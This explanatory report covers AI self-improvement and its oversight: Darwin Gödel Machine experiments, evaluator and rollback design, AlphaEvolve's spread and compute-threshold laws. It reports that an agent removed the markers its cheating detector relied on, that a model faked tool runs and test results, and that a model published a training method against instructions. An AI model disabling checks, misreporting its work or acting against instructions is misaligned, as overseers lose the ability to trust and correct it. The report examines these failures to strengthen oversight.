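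Another control kept only the latest working version, with no archive, and reached just 23.0%. The best agent's ancestors included two versions that scored lower than their parents, so a person who approved only edits that raised the score would have cut off the line that led to it. This is a reason to let agents explore freely inside a sandbox and require human approval only for versions that leave it.

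No person approved the individual edits. The researchers relied on sandboxes, time limits, a ban on changing anything outside the agent's own code, and an archive that let them trace and undo each change. They didn't deploy any of the resulting agents in real software development.

### The version that cheated

In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop the model from falsely reporting that it had used a tool, which it sometimes did when its input got very long. For example, it would write that it had run the tests and that all of them had passed, without running any.

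The researchers' detector relied on markers that the agent's code wrote whenever a real tool ran. If the model produced those markers in its own text, it was faking a tool run. One version earned the perfect score of 2.0 after only two edits by removing the code that wrote the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model could then keep faking tool runs without being detected. Another version made real progress but scored 1.67, so choosing by score would have favored the version that had disabled the detector.

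Zhang and colleagues hid the detector's code from the agent and found that cheating was more common when the code was visible. Hiding the code wasn't enough to prevent cheating, because the detector still relied on something the agent could edit.

### When the weights change too

The Darwin Gödel Machine could in principle rewrite its own training program, but Zhang and colleagues left that for later because of the cost. Some robots already update what they have learned while they work. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, a 2026 system from the robotics company Physical Intelligence that learns from its experience in use and from people's corrections. A robot that keeps missing a grasp can learn the recovery movement from an expert who steps in. This changes its policy, the learned controller (usually a neural network) that turns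 camera images into movements.

Nobody can read that change the way an engineer reads a rewritten search tool, so approval has to depend on tests run before and after it. The corrections also let people influence the system, since whoever takes over the arm chooses what it should learn. That influence weakens when the robot also learns from attempts it scored itself. If an automatic check counts a light touch as a firm grip, training can reinforce the mistake, and the robot will then act on it.

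Undoing a change is also harder outside a computer. Luo and colleagues note that restoring earlier software doesn't repair a damaged object. Similarly, restoring last week's version of the bank's agent doesn't undo the repairs it made to the bank's systems this week.

### How closed the loops are

Chen and colleagues sort the research by who checks each improvement:

- **Human in the loop:** a person reviews each change.
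- **Human on the loop:** an automatic signal judges changes, while people audit the results and control deployment.
- **Closed loop:** the system produces, checks and applies its own changes without human review.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey belong in the middle category, and closed loops are rare. Chen and colleagues think the most consequential kind of closed loop is a system that rewrites its own definition of "better" with nobody checking.

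The middle category, "on the loop", is very broad. It covers both an auditor who reads every accepted edit and one who glances at a chart once a month. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a borderline case, because no person judged individual edits, though the researchers examined the results and kept the agents out of real use.

Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they can see only the work that the leading laboratories publish. Closed loops may be more common inside those laboratories than in the papers. One person classified the papers, and 74% of them appeared in 2026, so there has been little time to learn whether most are reliable.

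The survey also found that systems now have less autonomy in judging their own work. Early systems often had a model criticise its own answers, which worked poorly without outside feedback and sometimes made the answers worse. Newer ones almost always use an external check, such as running the code. Developers therefore have a practical reason to keep the evaluator separate from the system it judges, even if they aren't concerned about safety.

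### Where a person can still decide

| Decision | For the bank's agent | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Reward lasting repairs, not the number of closed tickets | The goal omits something the bank needs |
| Evaluator | Choose the tests for each edit and who may change them | The tests rely on something the agent can edit |
| Editable parts | Allow changes to notes and tools, and forbid changes to tests, logs and permissions | An allowed change affects a forbidden part |
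| Commit step | Decide whether a tested edit goes into the working agent | The approver sees only a score |
| Compute allowance | Limit how many edits the agent may test each week | A harmful edit may need almost no computing |
| Rollback | Choose which version to restore, and when | The old code returns but bad notes and repairs remain |

The commit step can restore most of what self-modification removes. The agent edits a copy of itself while the approved version keeps working, so staff have a finished version to test and a handover when they replace the old one. As a result, the bank gets each improvement a day or two late. This works only if the agent's account lacks permission to change the live files, because the agent could ignore an instruction not to touch them.

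Rollback also needs preparation. If staff discover on day 30 that an edit from day 10 was faulty, restoring the code from day 9 discards three weeks of other edits, including good ones. Notes written by the faulty version may also mislead the restored one. The bank should save notes along with the code and record which version made each repair, so staff know which repairs to recheck.

### Why the evaluator matters most

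The other decisions depend on the evaluator's scores. People's objectives influence the system only through those scores. The approver at the commit step usually sees only edits that passed the tests, and staff may not think of a rollback until a score drops. Unlike a bad edit to a search tool, which harms searches, a bad edit to the evaluator affects the choice of every later version.

Chen and colleagues describe every improvement loop as resting on a claim that some signal can stand in for human judgement. They rank these signals from strongest to weakest, with formal proof checkers at the top and a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. The systems with the best-demonstrated gains tend to use the stronger signals.

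In *Towards Smarter and Safer Self-Improving AI*, a master's thesis from Carnegie Mellon University, Jaiswal (2026) describes agents that ran experiments on simulated robots. One change made a robot push a plug deeper into its socket, which raised the reward but lowered both measures of actual success. When the task was to pick up a nut, high training scores vanished under a stricter evaluation. Jaiswal also warns that an agent may know more about its own actions than its evaluator does, which could let it mislead the evaluator.

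The protected area therefore has to include everything the evaluator reads, such as logs and test data. Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring designs in which one part of the system can evaluate and halt the rest, and nothing can modify that part.

### A thousand useless edits

Even an honest evaluator lets some bad edits through by chance. Suppose the bank's agent proposes 1,000 useless edits to itself in a year, and each faces a test that wrongly passes 5% of useless edits. About 50 would get in, and to the bank's staff this would look like a year of steady self-improvement.

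For example, an agent that solves half of all repair tasks should solve about 30 on a 60-task test, but even if unchanged, it will solve 37 or more by luck about 5% of the time. If 37 is the pass mark, an edit that raises the true success rate to 60% passes only about 45% of the time.

The table compares some ways to tighten the test, using Zhang and colleagues' estimate of $350 to test one agent on 60 SWE-bench tasks.

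| Test | Useless edits accepted, out of 1,000 | Chance that a useful edit passes | Cost of testing 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 tasks, pass at 37 | About 50 | 45% | $350,000 |
| 60 tasks, pass at 40 | About 7 | 18% | $350,000 |
| 60 tasks, pass at 37, then 60 fresh tasks with the same pass mark | 2 or 3 | 20% | About $367,500 |
| 120 tasks, pass at 74 | About 7 | 39% | $700,000 |

Raising the pass mark adds no computing cost, but it rejects most of the useful edits. Retesting on a fresh test set keeps slightly more of them, admits fewer useless ones and adds only $17,500, because only the 50 or so edits that passed the first test are retested. Doubling the length of the test for every edit keeps far more useful edits but costs twice as much.

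The second set has to contain tasks the agent has never seen. Repeating the first 60 would reduce the effect of luck, but an edit that happens to suit those tasks would pass again. In the Darwin Gödel Machine's Polyglot run, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks that guided the search, but the best agent reached only 30.7% on the full benchmark. About a third of the apparent gain disappeared. A fresh set also becomes less reliable with repeated use, as any hidden test does, so someone has to keep collecting new tasks.

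Better tests also reduce how much people have to read. If 20 of the 1,000 edits are useful, the first test alone passes about 49 useless edits and 9 useful ones, so 84% of what reaches the approver is useless. After the fresh test, only six or seven edits remain, about four of them useful, and one person could study those properly.

None of this would have stopped the version that removed the markers. It would have passed any number of fresh tests because it had disabled the measurement. Only a person who read the edit, or a rule that prevented the system from changing the markers, could have stopped it.

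### Testing the 2024 call

In 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists from China and the West, called for no AI system to "be able to" copy or improve itself without "explicit human approval and assistance" (quoted in Bodkin et al.). This is a high standard because a developer would have to make unapproved changes impossible, not just forbid them.

The first difficulty is defining "improve". Read broadly, the word covers the bank agent's note about its search tool, and a person would have to approve every such line. The narrow reading covers only recursive improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself. Luo and colleagues found that the robot studies they reviewed have yet to isolate any gain of that kind, so the rule would apply to almost nothing in their field. Zhang and colleagues needed a $10,000 control run to estimate how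 much of their gain depended on better agents doing the editing, and they could make that estimate only afterwards. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from recursive self-improvement. *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, where she works, reports no consensus on what the new oversight should look like.

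Nobody knows whether an edit is an improvement until someone has tested it. A rule that covered only improvements would also leave out useless and harmful changes, such as the 50 lucky edits in the example. It would work better if it covered any lasting change that a system makes to its own notes, code, evaluator or weights.

Taken literally, the sentence also leaves out successor training, because a model that builds another model isn't improving itself. Yet the largest developers make most of their progress by training successors. The ban on copying is broader than it may seem, because the Darwin Gödel Machine copies an agent for every edit.

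"Approval" is just as open to interpretation. People approved the Darwin Gödel Machine's run as a whole, chose its tests and paid for its computing. A developer could call that explicit approval and assistance, although nobody had seen any of the 80 edits when the run began. Approving each one would have been easy at that scale, since about half of the new versions could still edit code, or roughly three a day over two weeks. If an agent proposed 1,000 edits a week, people would need tests to narrow them down first, or would have to approve them by class, as with small experiments. The right kind of approval depends on what the system would change.

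| Change | Approval that would fit the call |
|---|---|
| A note that disappears after the task | None |
| A lasting note | A person approves the type of note in advance and reads a sample each week |
| A tool or prompt | A named person reads the edit and its results on fresh tasks before it goes live |
| The evaluator, logs or permissions | The agent may only suggest a change, and someone outside the project decides |
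| Lasting changes to weights | Staff test a saved version as they would a new model before it replaces the old one |

A developer can build the need for human assistance into a system that changes itself. The live agent could load only digitally signed code, and a person could hold the signing key on a device that the agent can't reach. A tired engineer might still sign an edit without reading it, but unsigned edits couldn't take effect.

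## When gains spread beyond the developer who found them

A signing key can keep an unapproved edit out of one company's agent, but it can't stop another company from reading about the edit and copying it. Once a gain leaves the developer who found it, each later user decides separately whether to adopt it, and the finder can rarely take it back. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for better algorithms, is an example. Google and several outside teams have published enough to trace its path from private tool to general use.

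### What AlphaEvolve found

A person gives AlphaEvolve a starting program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluator that scores each version. The system repeatedly draws earlier programs from a database, prompts a language model to edit them, runs the result and stores it with its score. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes using two Gemini models, a fast one to try many ideas and a stronger one for occasional better suggestions. AlphaEvolve rewrites other programs, not itself as the Darwin Gödel Machine does, and Google uses some of those programs to train the models that AlphaEvolve runs on.

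The company's announcement, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), lists these gains:

- A scheduling rule for Google's data centres recovers, on average, 0.7% of the company's computing worldwide.
- A better way to split up large matrix multiplications made one part of Gemini's training code 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.
- New low-level code made FlashAttention, a widely used method for running Transformers on graphics chips, up to 32.5% faster.
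- A rewritten circuit, without some unnecessary bits, went into a forthcoming version of Google's AI chip.

The second gain closes an improvement loop, but a small one. For the earlier example of a 90-day, $216 million run, a 1% saving is about 22 hours and $2.2 million. The two percentages imply that the improved code took up only about 5% of training time, because running it 23% faster cuts its running time by about 19%, and 19% of 5% is roughly 1%. Even if that code took no time, training would be only about 5% shorter. Google DeepMind says the system also cut the engineering time for this kind of work from weeks to days, which may matter more.

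People at Google could refuse each of these changes. The scheduling rule is ordinary code that engineers can read and switch off. The circuit had to pass checks that it still gave correct answers before engineers adopted it, and they can't remove it from chips that have already been made.

### From private tool to product

Outsiders learned of the scheduling rule when Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on May 14, 2025, after Google had been using the rule for more than a year. Novikov and colleagues published the method, the format of the prompts and edits, the names of the models, and a public notebook of the mathematical results, but Google kept the system's own code private. At the time, the company had not given outside researchers access to the system, according to Scientific American's *New Google AI Chatbot Tackles Complex Math and Science*.

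This partial openness let outsiders check only some of the claims. Anyone can use the notebook to confirm that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best general method since 1969, but nobody outside Google can confirm the 0.7% figure.

Google Cloud, Google's computing rental business, opened a private preview of AlphaEvolve in December 2025 and began selling it to all customers on July 9, 2026 (Nawalgaria and Tamulevičius, *Solve harder problems with AlphaEvolve, now available to everyone on Google Cloud*, 2026). By then, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve to design its next chips, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026).

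The payments company Klarna, a customer, used the tool to improve a large training pipeline. The system tried nearly 6,000 programs over three weeks, and Klarna says that training throughput doubled while the model got better. That claim comes from a sales announcement, and the pipeline may have been inefficient to begin with. Still, a tool that made Google's training 1% faster may have made Klarna's twice as fast.

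Google has less control at this stage. The customer writes the evaluator and can run it on its own machines, sending Google only the scores. Google can close an account, but it may not know what the customer wants the program for, and the customer keeps any program it has already received. Each customer has to make its own decisions about benchmarks, review and release. Dmitrii Batkovich of JetBrains, a software company that also used the system, says his engineers "still own the benchmark, review, and release decision".

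### How well the copies work

The first open copy, *OpenEvolve* (2025), appeared on May 20, six days after AlphaEvolve's announcement. Its developer tested it on a problem from Google's white paper, which asks for 26 non-overlapping circles inside a square with the largest possible sum of radii. The sum was about 1.87 on the first attempt, about 2.32 after 100 generations, and 2.634 with the final program, compared with 2.635 for AlphaEvolve.

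OpenEvolve's developer reports a result of 2.634, which is close to that of Google's AlphaEvolve but, to three decimals, only equals the record AlphaEvolve broke. The developer also helped when progress stalled, by starting a second phase with new settings and a prompt that suggested optimisation techniques.

A later copy of AlphaEvolve, *ShinkaEvolve* from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing with only 150 sampled programs, according to its technical report, *ShinkaEvolve* (2025). It also found new ways to balance the load among the specialised parts of mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to only a few of those parts. These could help with training large models, so a copy of Google's method built outside the company was now producing its own training ideas.

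*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) tested another open system on nine problem instances from Google's white paper. The system matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five, but fell well short on a group of problems about autocorrelation, a measure of how a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. Using a small model whose weights anyone can download, it beat AlphaEvolve's circle-packing scores at about a tenth of the cost of using leading closed models.

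Part of this success may come from newer models. The main CodeEvolve runs used Gemini 2.5, a generation later than the models behind the original AlphaEvolve results, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve performed better with better underlying models. Anyone who runs an open copy can therefore upgrade it whenever any developer releases a better model. OpenEvolve's developer got the best circle packing by combining models from Google and Anthropic, so if one supplier had refused access, other models would still have been available.

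The elaborate design of code-evolution systems may not matter much either. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026) finds that much simpler programs can perform about as well as these systems, some of which have thousands of lines of code. If so, keeping AlphaEvolve's code secret did little to stop others from getting similar results.

None of the copies has been shown to reproduce Google's data-centre savings. A laptop can check a circle packing against a public scoring rule, whereas a data-centre scheduler needs a realistic test built from Google's own workloads. Outsiders copied the search method within days, but a rival that wanted the same 0.7% saving would need its own evaluator and data centres.

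### A result that OpenAI couldn't withdraw

Google's staff chose what to publish about AlphaEvolve and when. In the 2026 case described earlier, a model published its improved training method against instructions, so OpenAI's staff did not get to make that choice. Withdrawing the result removed only the original copy, and the gain passed from one company's AI to another's through public work.

### The routes a gain can take

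Papers, code and products carried AlphaEvolve outwards. The table lists the common routes, including some that involve no decision to share.

| Route | Who can decide | What they decide | Whether they can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | The researchers and their managers | Whether to publish, when, and in how much detail | No, because readers keep what they learned |
| Open code | The owner of the code | Whether to release it, and on what licence | Rarely, because existing copies stay in use |
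| Open-weight models | The developer's executives | Whether to publish the weights | No |
| Distillation | The developer, through limits on customers, and the copier | Who may collect a model's answers, and how many | The developer can close accounts but can't recover the answers |
| Staff moves | The employee and the new employer | Whether to change jobs | No, because the employee still knows what worked |
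| Products | The seller | Who may buy, and for what | Partly, because customers keep their results |
| Independent rediscovery | Only the second finder | Whether to look, and whether to use the result | The first finder has no say |

The legal terms of release affect the second row. Sakana AI's *ShinkaEvolve* uses the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone copy and change the code. If the company deleted its repository, users could keep working from their own copies.

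Staff moves are the hardest route to control. Suppose a laboratory has tested 40 ideas and found that two work. An engineer who leaves without taking any files still knows which two, and can spare her next employer from testing the other 38. A confidentiality agreement can forbid her from handing over documents, but nobody can stop what she knows from influencing which experiments she proposes first.

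Distillation is different because the developer means to share only individual answers. As OpenAI has warned, the copier can reproduce the model's abilities without its safeguards. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want several American agencies and Congress to help companies counter distillation. They also want intelligence agencies and others to agree on security guidelines against theft of model weights, which needs no approval from the developer, and to test those guidelines in a government facility.

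### How fast others catch up

Epoch AI measures how long an open-weight model takes to match the score of a leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index. It put the average lag at about three months in data up to October 2025 and about four months in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute estimates a lag of four to seven months for cyber ability alone.

The two estimates are compatible because they measure different things. An open-weight model can catch up on the index by being good at mathematics and coding while still lagging at breaking into networks. The institute's figure is more useful for judging how long hospitals or banks have to fix their software, and the index for judging how long a developer generally stays ahead. The change from three months to four is too small to show by itself that the gap is widening, since one strong release can move the average.

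Neither figure measures how long a single method takes to spread. OpenEvolve took six days. Reproducing a model takes longer because a developer also needs data, chips and a training run, even if it already knows every method involved.

Both lags also start at public release, which is too late for studying the improvement loop. Anthropic's staff had used Mythos for about three and a half months before the public got a model of that class. An open-weight model that matched the public one four months after its release would be about seven and a half months behind Anthropic's researchers. A regulator who relied on the published lag would underestimate Anthropic's lead by almost half.

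### Why nobody approves the total

Suppose a university group publishes a training method that needs 20% less computing. A chip company then releases a software library that saves another 10%. A start-up shares a way of choosing data that saves 15%, and an AI agent improves an open codebase by 5%. If the savings don't overlap, a developer who uses all four needs this much of the original computing:

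0.80 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 0.58

A model that cost $100 million to train now costs about $58 million. Each of the four contributors made a reasonable decision about its own work, perhaps after a careful review, but none of them decided that training should become 42% cheaper. If the chip company had refused to release its library, the saving would have been about 35%.

*The Reality of Recursive Improvement*, an essay on how AI speeds up its own development, argues that this scattered process is what recursive improvement looks like in practice. Many specialised tools make many tasks easier, people connect the tools, and no single "self" does the improving. It gives the example of automatic differentiation, software that works out the calculations a network needs in order to learn. Researchers used to derive these by hand for each kind of model. Once software did this, many more people could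 design networks.

The essay describes this as less dangerous than a single machine rewriting itself. That is right in one respect, because no single system has to be trusted with the whole process. But there is also no single process to stop. A legal rule against "a system improving itself" would not cover the university, the chip company or the start-up in the example.

The volume of published work makes it harder still to keep track. In Chen and colleagues' main sample, papers on AI self-improvement rose from fewer than ten a quarter in early 2024 to about 500 in the second quarter of 2026, or more than five a day. Their search favoured recent work, so the real growth may be smaller, but assessing every paper would still be a full-time job for someone at a laboratory.

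One developer can refuse to use or publish a method. How much time that buys depends on how many others are looking for it. Suppose each of the other teams has a 5% chance of finding the method in any month. The chance that at least one finds it within six months is:

1 − 0.95^(6 × number of teams)

Suppose other teams each have an independent 5% chance per month of finding the same gain. With two such teams, the chance that at least one finds it within six months is 46%. With ten, it's 95%, and the average wait is about two and a half months. If agents triple each team's monthly chance to 15%, even two teams have an 86% chance of finding it within six months. Automation therefore weakens the effect of one developer's refusal to proceed.

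The formula assumes the teams search independently. Teams that use the same AI models and read the same papers may all try the same idea in the same month, or all miss it. A method that depends on rare data or very large experiments might stay secret much longer. A developer that wants to hold something back should therefore ask who else could find it, and with what resources, before assuming the delay will last.

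### Publishing, delaying, sharing or keeping a gain secret

Google kept AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule private for over a year, published the method, shared the system with selected customers, and delayed general sale until July 2026. Other developers that find such gains face the same choices, usually with less time to decide.

Publishing lets outsiders find mistakes. For example, someone elsewhere may show that a training method the laboratory believed harmless makes models harder to monitor. Smaller groups also benefit, and governments learn what has become possible. But everyone gets the method at once, including people who would use it carelessly, and any gain that makes training cheaper lets more groups build powerful models. For ordinary efficiency gains, the argument for publishing is strong, because rivals will probably find them soon anyway and outsiders learn little if nobody shares.

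Delaying publication makes sense when someone will use the time. If a laboratory finds that its new method weakens a model's written reasoning, it might wait two months while its safety staff build a monitor that doesn't depend on that reasoning, and then publish both. If nobody worked on the problem during those two months, the delay would only give other teams time to find the method without the monitor. The laboratory should write down the reason for the delay and when it will review the decision.

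Limited sharing works best when the recipients can use a head start. Fist and colleagues point out that defenders can use a strong new model to find and repair software flaws before attackers get similar abilities. Biology is harder, they argue, because nobody can patch the human body in the same way. Giving a dangerous biological method to a few laboratories early might therefore improve safety much less than early sharing does for software, while still increasing the number of people who could leak it.

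Keeping a gain secret leaves the decision open longest, because the developer can still publish later, while publication can't be undone. This is an advantage when nobody yet understands the risk. It also matters for gains in AI research itself, since a developer can stop using a private method much more easily than it can persuade the whole field to stop.

But secrecy gives that choice to a very small group with an interest in the answer. Fist and colleagues warn that a wider gap between internal and public models could give a company economic power or an advantage in areas such as cyber operations. They call this speculative, and cite the Dutch East India Company and the tobacco industry as cases where companies used such imbalances to do great harm. A secret method that speeds up research also makes the company's forecasts and promises harder to check. Regulators might think they have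 two years to prepare for an ability the company expects in eight months.

A developer can keep a method secret while disclosing how important it is. For example, it could tell an outside evaluator that it has found a way to train an equally capable model with 30% less compute, let the evaluator confirm the saving, and agree on a date for reconsidering publication. Telling the evaluator in confidence is better than announcing the figure, which would encourage rivals to look for the same method. Rivals could still look for it anyway, but someone outside the company would know what it had found and could object if it broke the agreement.

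A person also has to control publication. If a research agent can post to public websites, it may publish something before the company has decided whether to, even if the company has a careful publication policy, as happened at OpenAI. Agents should be able to draft papers and prepare code, but only a named person should be able to release them, using an account on a system the agents can't reach. That person needs to read the work first, including any attached data and code, because a harmless-looking paper may have the company's unpublished training recipe in its appendix.

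## Writing a legal trigger based on training compute

Lawmakers can still regulate all the companies that use a method after it has spread, if they can define which developers and models the rules cover. Most laws on advanced AI define this with a compute threshold.

### Why lawmakers chose compute

According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), officials applying the EU's AI Act could not write a precise list of abilities, because general-purpose models can do so many things. They chose training compute, which combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number. For many large language models, a developer can estimate it with this formula:

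C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6PD, where C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of weights, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. With 400 billion weights and 40 trillion tokens, C is about 9.6 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold in American state laws.

A developer can also work from its hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is how many seconds they run, H is each chip's top speed in FLOP per second, and U is the share of that speed the run achieves. The earlier example of a large run used 50,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can do 989 trillion FLOP per second and the run achieves half of that, as in one of the Commission's examples, the run uses about 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP. It would pass 10²⁵ on its fifth day and 10²⁶ on its 47th.

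Managers can do this calculation before the run starts because they have to reserve the chips in advance, so a company can tell from its plans whether the law will apply. An auditor can later check the estimate against job logs and electricity records. Models trained with more compute have also generally been more capable, though the Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for ability.

The Commission accepts estimates that are wrong by up to 30%. A developer could therefore honestly report 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a run that uses 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. The developer has to keep tracking the total during training and notify the Commission if the run turns out larger than planned.

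### What the laws count and require

The 10²⁶ figure dates from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but states have kept the number. Illinois's threshold matches it, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

| Law | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and secure the model |
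| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Publish a report with each released model, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as California, but with 72 hours to report incidents |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly independent audit of large developers |
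| US Executive Order 14110, now revoked | 10²⁶ FLOP | Report to the federal government |

California counts the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning (further training, usually on a narrower set of examples), reinforcement learning or other "material modifications", according to AGORA's archive copy of the act, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York uses the same definition in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that later training can therefore push a model over the threshold. If pretraining takes 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning takes 4 × 10²⁵, the law applies because the total, 1.1 × 10²⁶, exceeds the threshold.

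The state definitions don't mention synthetic data, which is training examples written by another model. The European Commission counts the compute used to generate it, unless the developer makes the data public. If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Developers may leave out the compute they use for safety tests and the compute that trained a stronger "parent" model whose answers they used for distillation.

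In the EU, a company that modifies another provider's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. For an original that took 10²⁵ FLOP, that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A company that passes this limit when modifying one of the riskiest models must meet all the obligations for such models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

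If three unrelated companies each added 30% in turn, the model's total compute would almost double, but none of them would have crossed the threshold. A developer can't get the same result by hiring contractors, because the Commission counts work done on the developer's behalf as part of the same model.

Illinois, California and New York all base their triggers on revenue as well as compute. In all three, the heavier duties, which include publishing a safety framework, fall on developers that, together with their affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. Illinois differs mainly in requiring audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* starts the audits in 2028, gives auditors access to unredacted documents, and bars any financial interest between auditor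 and developer.

Revenue indicates fairly well whether a company can afford the paperwork, but it is a poor measure of how much research the company does. A start-up with $10 billion from investors and no customers could train a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and avoid the audit.

None of the three state laws requires anyone to approve a training run. New York's original act would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but legislators removed the ban in March 2026. They also cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Cooley. The new maximum is less than 0.5% of the $216 million that the 90-day run would cost.

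Europe's law covers internal use poorly because its duties fall on whoever places a model on the market. The Commission treats everything from the start of pretraining as part of one model's lifecycle, so it expects developers to assess risks well before release. But a model that never reaches the market, such as the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, may fall outside the rules.

The state laws directly address the risks of internal use by requiring large developers to send the state a confidential summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A developer that produced a new generation of models every 30 days could produce three between summaries.

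### How automated research slips under the threshold

Suppose a developer's agents run 400 experiments of 5 × 10²³ FLOP each, then combine the best ideas in a final run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The project uses about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the final run is below both the European and American thresholds. A developer could leave most of its compute uncounted this way without trying to avoid the law, since by one estimate final runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024.

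Under the European rules, developers may leave exploratory research out of a model's compute total if it improves the model "only through lessons learnt by humans". This exemption fits a laboratory where people read the results and choose the next training recipe. If agents read the results and rewrite the training code, the exemption may not apply, and the Commission's general rule would count every experiment that contributed to the model's abilities. The developer in the example would then exceed the European threshold by a factor of about 20.

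The Commission may not have intended this, and its guidelines aren't binding. The wording also gives developers a reason to have a person sign off on each result, even if that person learned nothing from it.

Better models can also come from smaller training runs. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. OpenAI apparently got more from reinforcement learning on a smaller base model. A regulator who ranked the two by training compute would have put GPT-4.5 first.

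Distillation widens the gap further. A company might spend 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP training a model on the answers of a parent model that took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. New York's original act would have counted the smaller model as a frontier model because of its parent, but legislators removed that clause too. Neither Europe nor the states now add the parent's compute to the smaller model's total.

Self-modification may involve no training run to count. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved without any change to its model's weights. Its search cost $22,000, which would buy about 2 × 10²² FLOP if spent entirely on chip time at $2 an hour. That is one five-thousandth of the state threshold. Under the state laws, a rewritten tool might count as a "material modification", but the developer would add to the total only the compute that the change required.

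The bill that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed defined modification more broadly. Its definition covered giving a model new tools or data, removing its safeguards, and combining it with other software. A definition like this would include the rewritten search tool, but also most ordinary products that use a model, so it needs a further test of which changes matter.

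### How quickly a threshold goes out of date

Even if a developer makes no attempt to stay under a threshold, better algorithms reduce the compute it needs. The time until a given level of ability falls below the threshold is:

t = ln(C / T) / ln(g)

As training becomes more efficient, the compute needed to reach a given level of ability can fall below a legal threshold. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be matched with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in two years, and with less than the EU's 10²⁵ threshold about a month later. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the compute needed will fall below that threshold in about 15 months.

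| Yearly gain in efficiency | FLOP needed after one year to match a 10²⁶ model | Time until it takes less than 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 7 months |

Estimates of the gain differ partly because they measure different things. Cunningham and colleagues use the threefold figure, which measures the general fall in the compute needed for a given level of ability. Estimates of 16-fold to 60-fold compare the first model to reach a score with later models that match it using much less compute. Developers of the later models can copy the first developer's methods, so they improve faster than it did. They may also have tuned their models to the test, which would make these estimates too high.

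The sixfold rate is a middle case. The threefold trend could reach it if AI speeds up research, because doubling the pace would fit two years of progress into one and raise the yearly gain from threefold to ninefold.

The catch-up rate matters most for a threshold when the danger is that many groups will obtain a harmful ability. The general rate is a better guide to how fast the leading developers are improving. They will probably stay above the threshold anyway because they keep buying more chips. The larger problem with them is that the law doesn't cover what happens between big training runs.

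Legislation is slow by comparison. New York's governor signed the original RAISE Act in December 2025, and the amended version takes effect in January 2027. If training efficiency tripled between those dates, a developer could use a third of the compute in January 2027 to match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations in December 2025.

A fixed threshold also covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* gives projections of about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, up from a handful in 2026. But if the compute needed to match a given model falls threefold a year, developers in 2030 could match a 2026 model of that size with about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Regulators would have far more models to deal with, and the threshold would still miss many that are as capable as today's best.

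### Other triggers, and how developers could avoid them

Lawmakers could lower the threshold over time. The European Commission can already adjust the EU's threshold through secondary legislation. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature would have to adopt them. New York's regulator can write new reporting rules under the amended act.

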